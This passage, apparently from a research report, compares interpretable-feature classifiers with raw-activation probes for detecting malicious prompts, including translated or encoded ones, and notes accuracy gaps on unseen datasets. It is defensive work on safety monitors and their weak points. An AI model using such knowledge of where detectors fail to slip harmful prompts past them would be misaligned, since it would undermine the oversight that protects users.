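The features also worked better on unfamiliar text, with an AUROC of 96% on prompts that were translated into other languages or encoded, compared with 90% for raw activations. On prompts written by people, however, raw activations did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet, the larger of the two models tested. Bricken and colleagues called their results preliminary and described raw activations as a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy matters most.

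Finding a shortcut doesn't show that it causes most of the errors on new data. *Prompted to Discriminate* cites a 2026 study by Fomin that left whole datasets out of training. The AUROC of classifiers for malicious prompts was 8 to 16 points lower on the excluded datasets than on familiar ones, but shortcuts among the interpretable features did not account for the gap. Inspecting features is a good way to find confounds such as the formatting instructions, but measuring how well the templates work on prompts from a new source requires testing them on such prompts.
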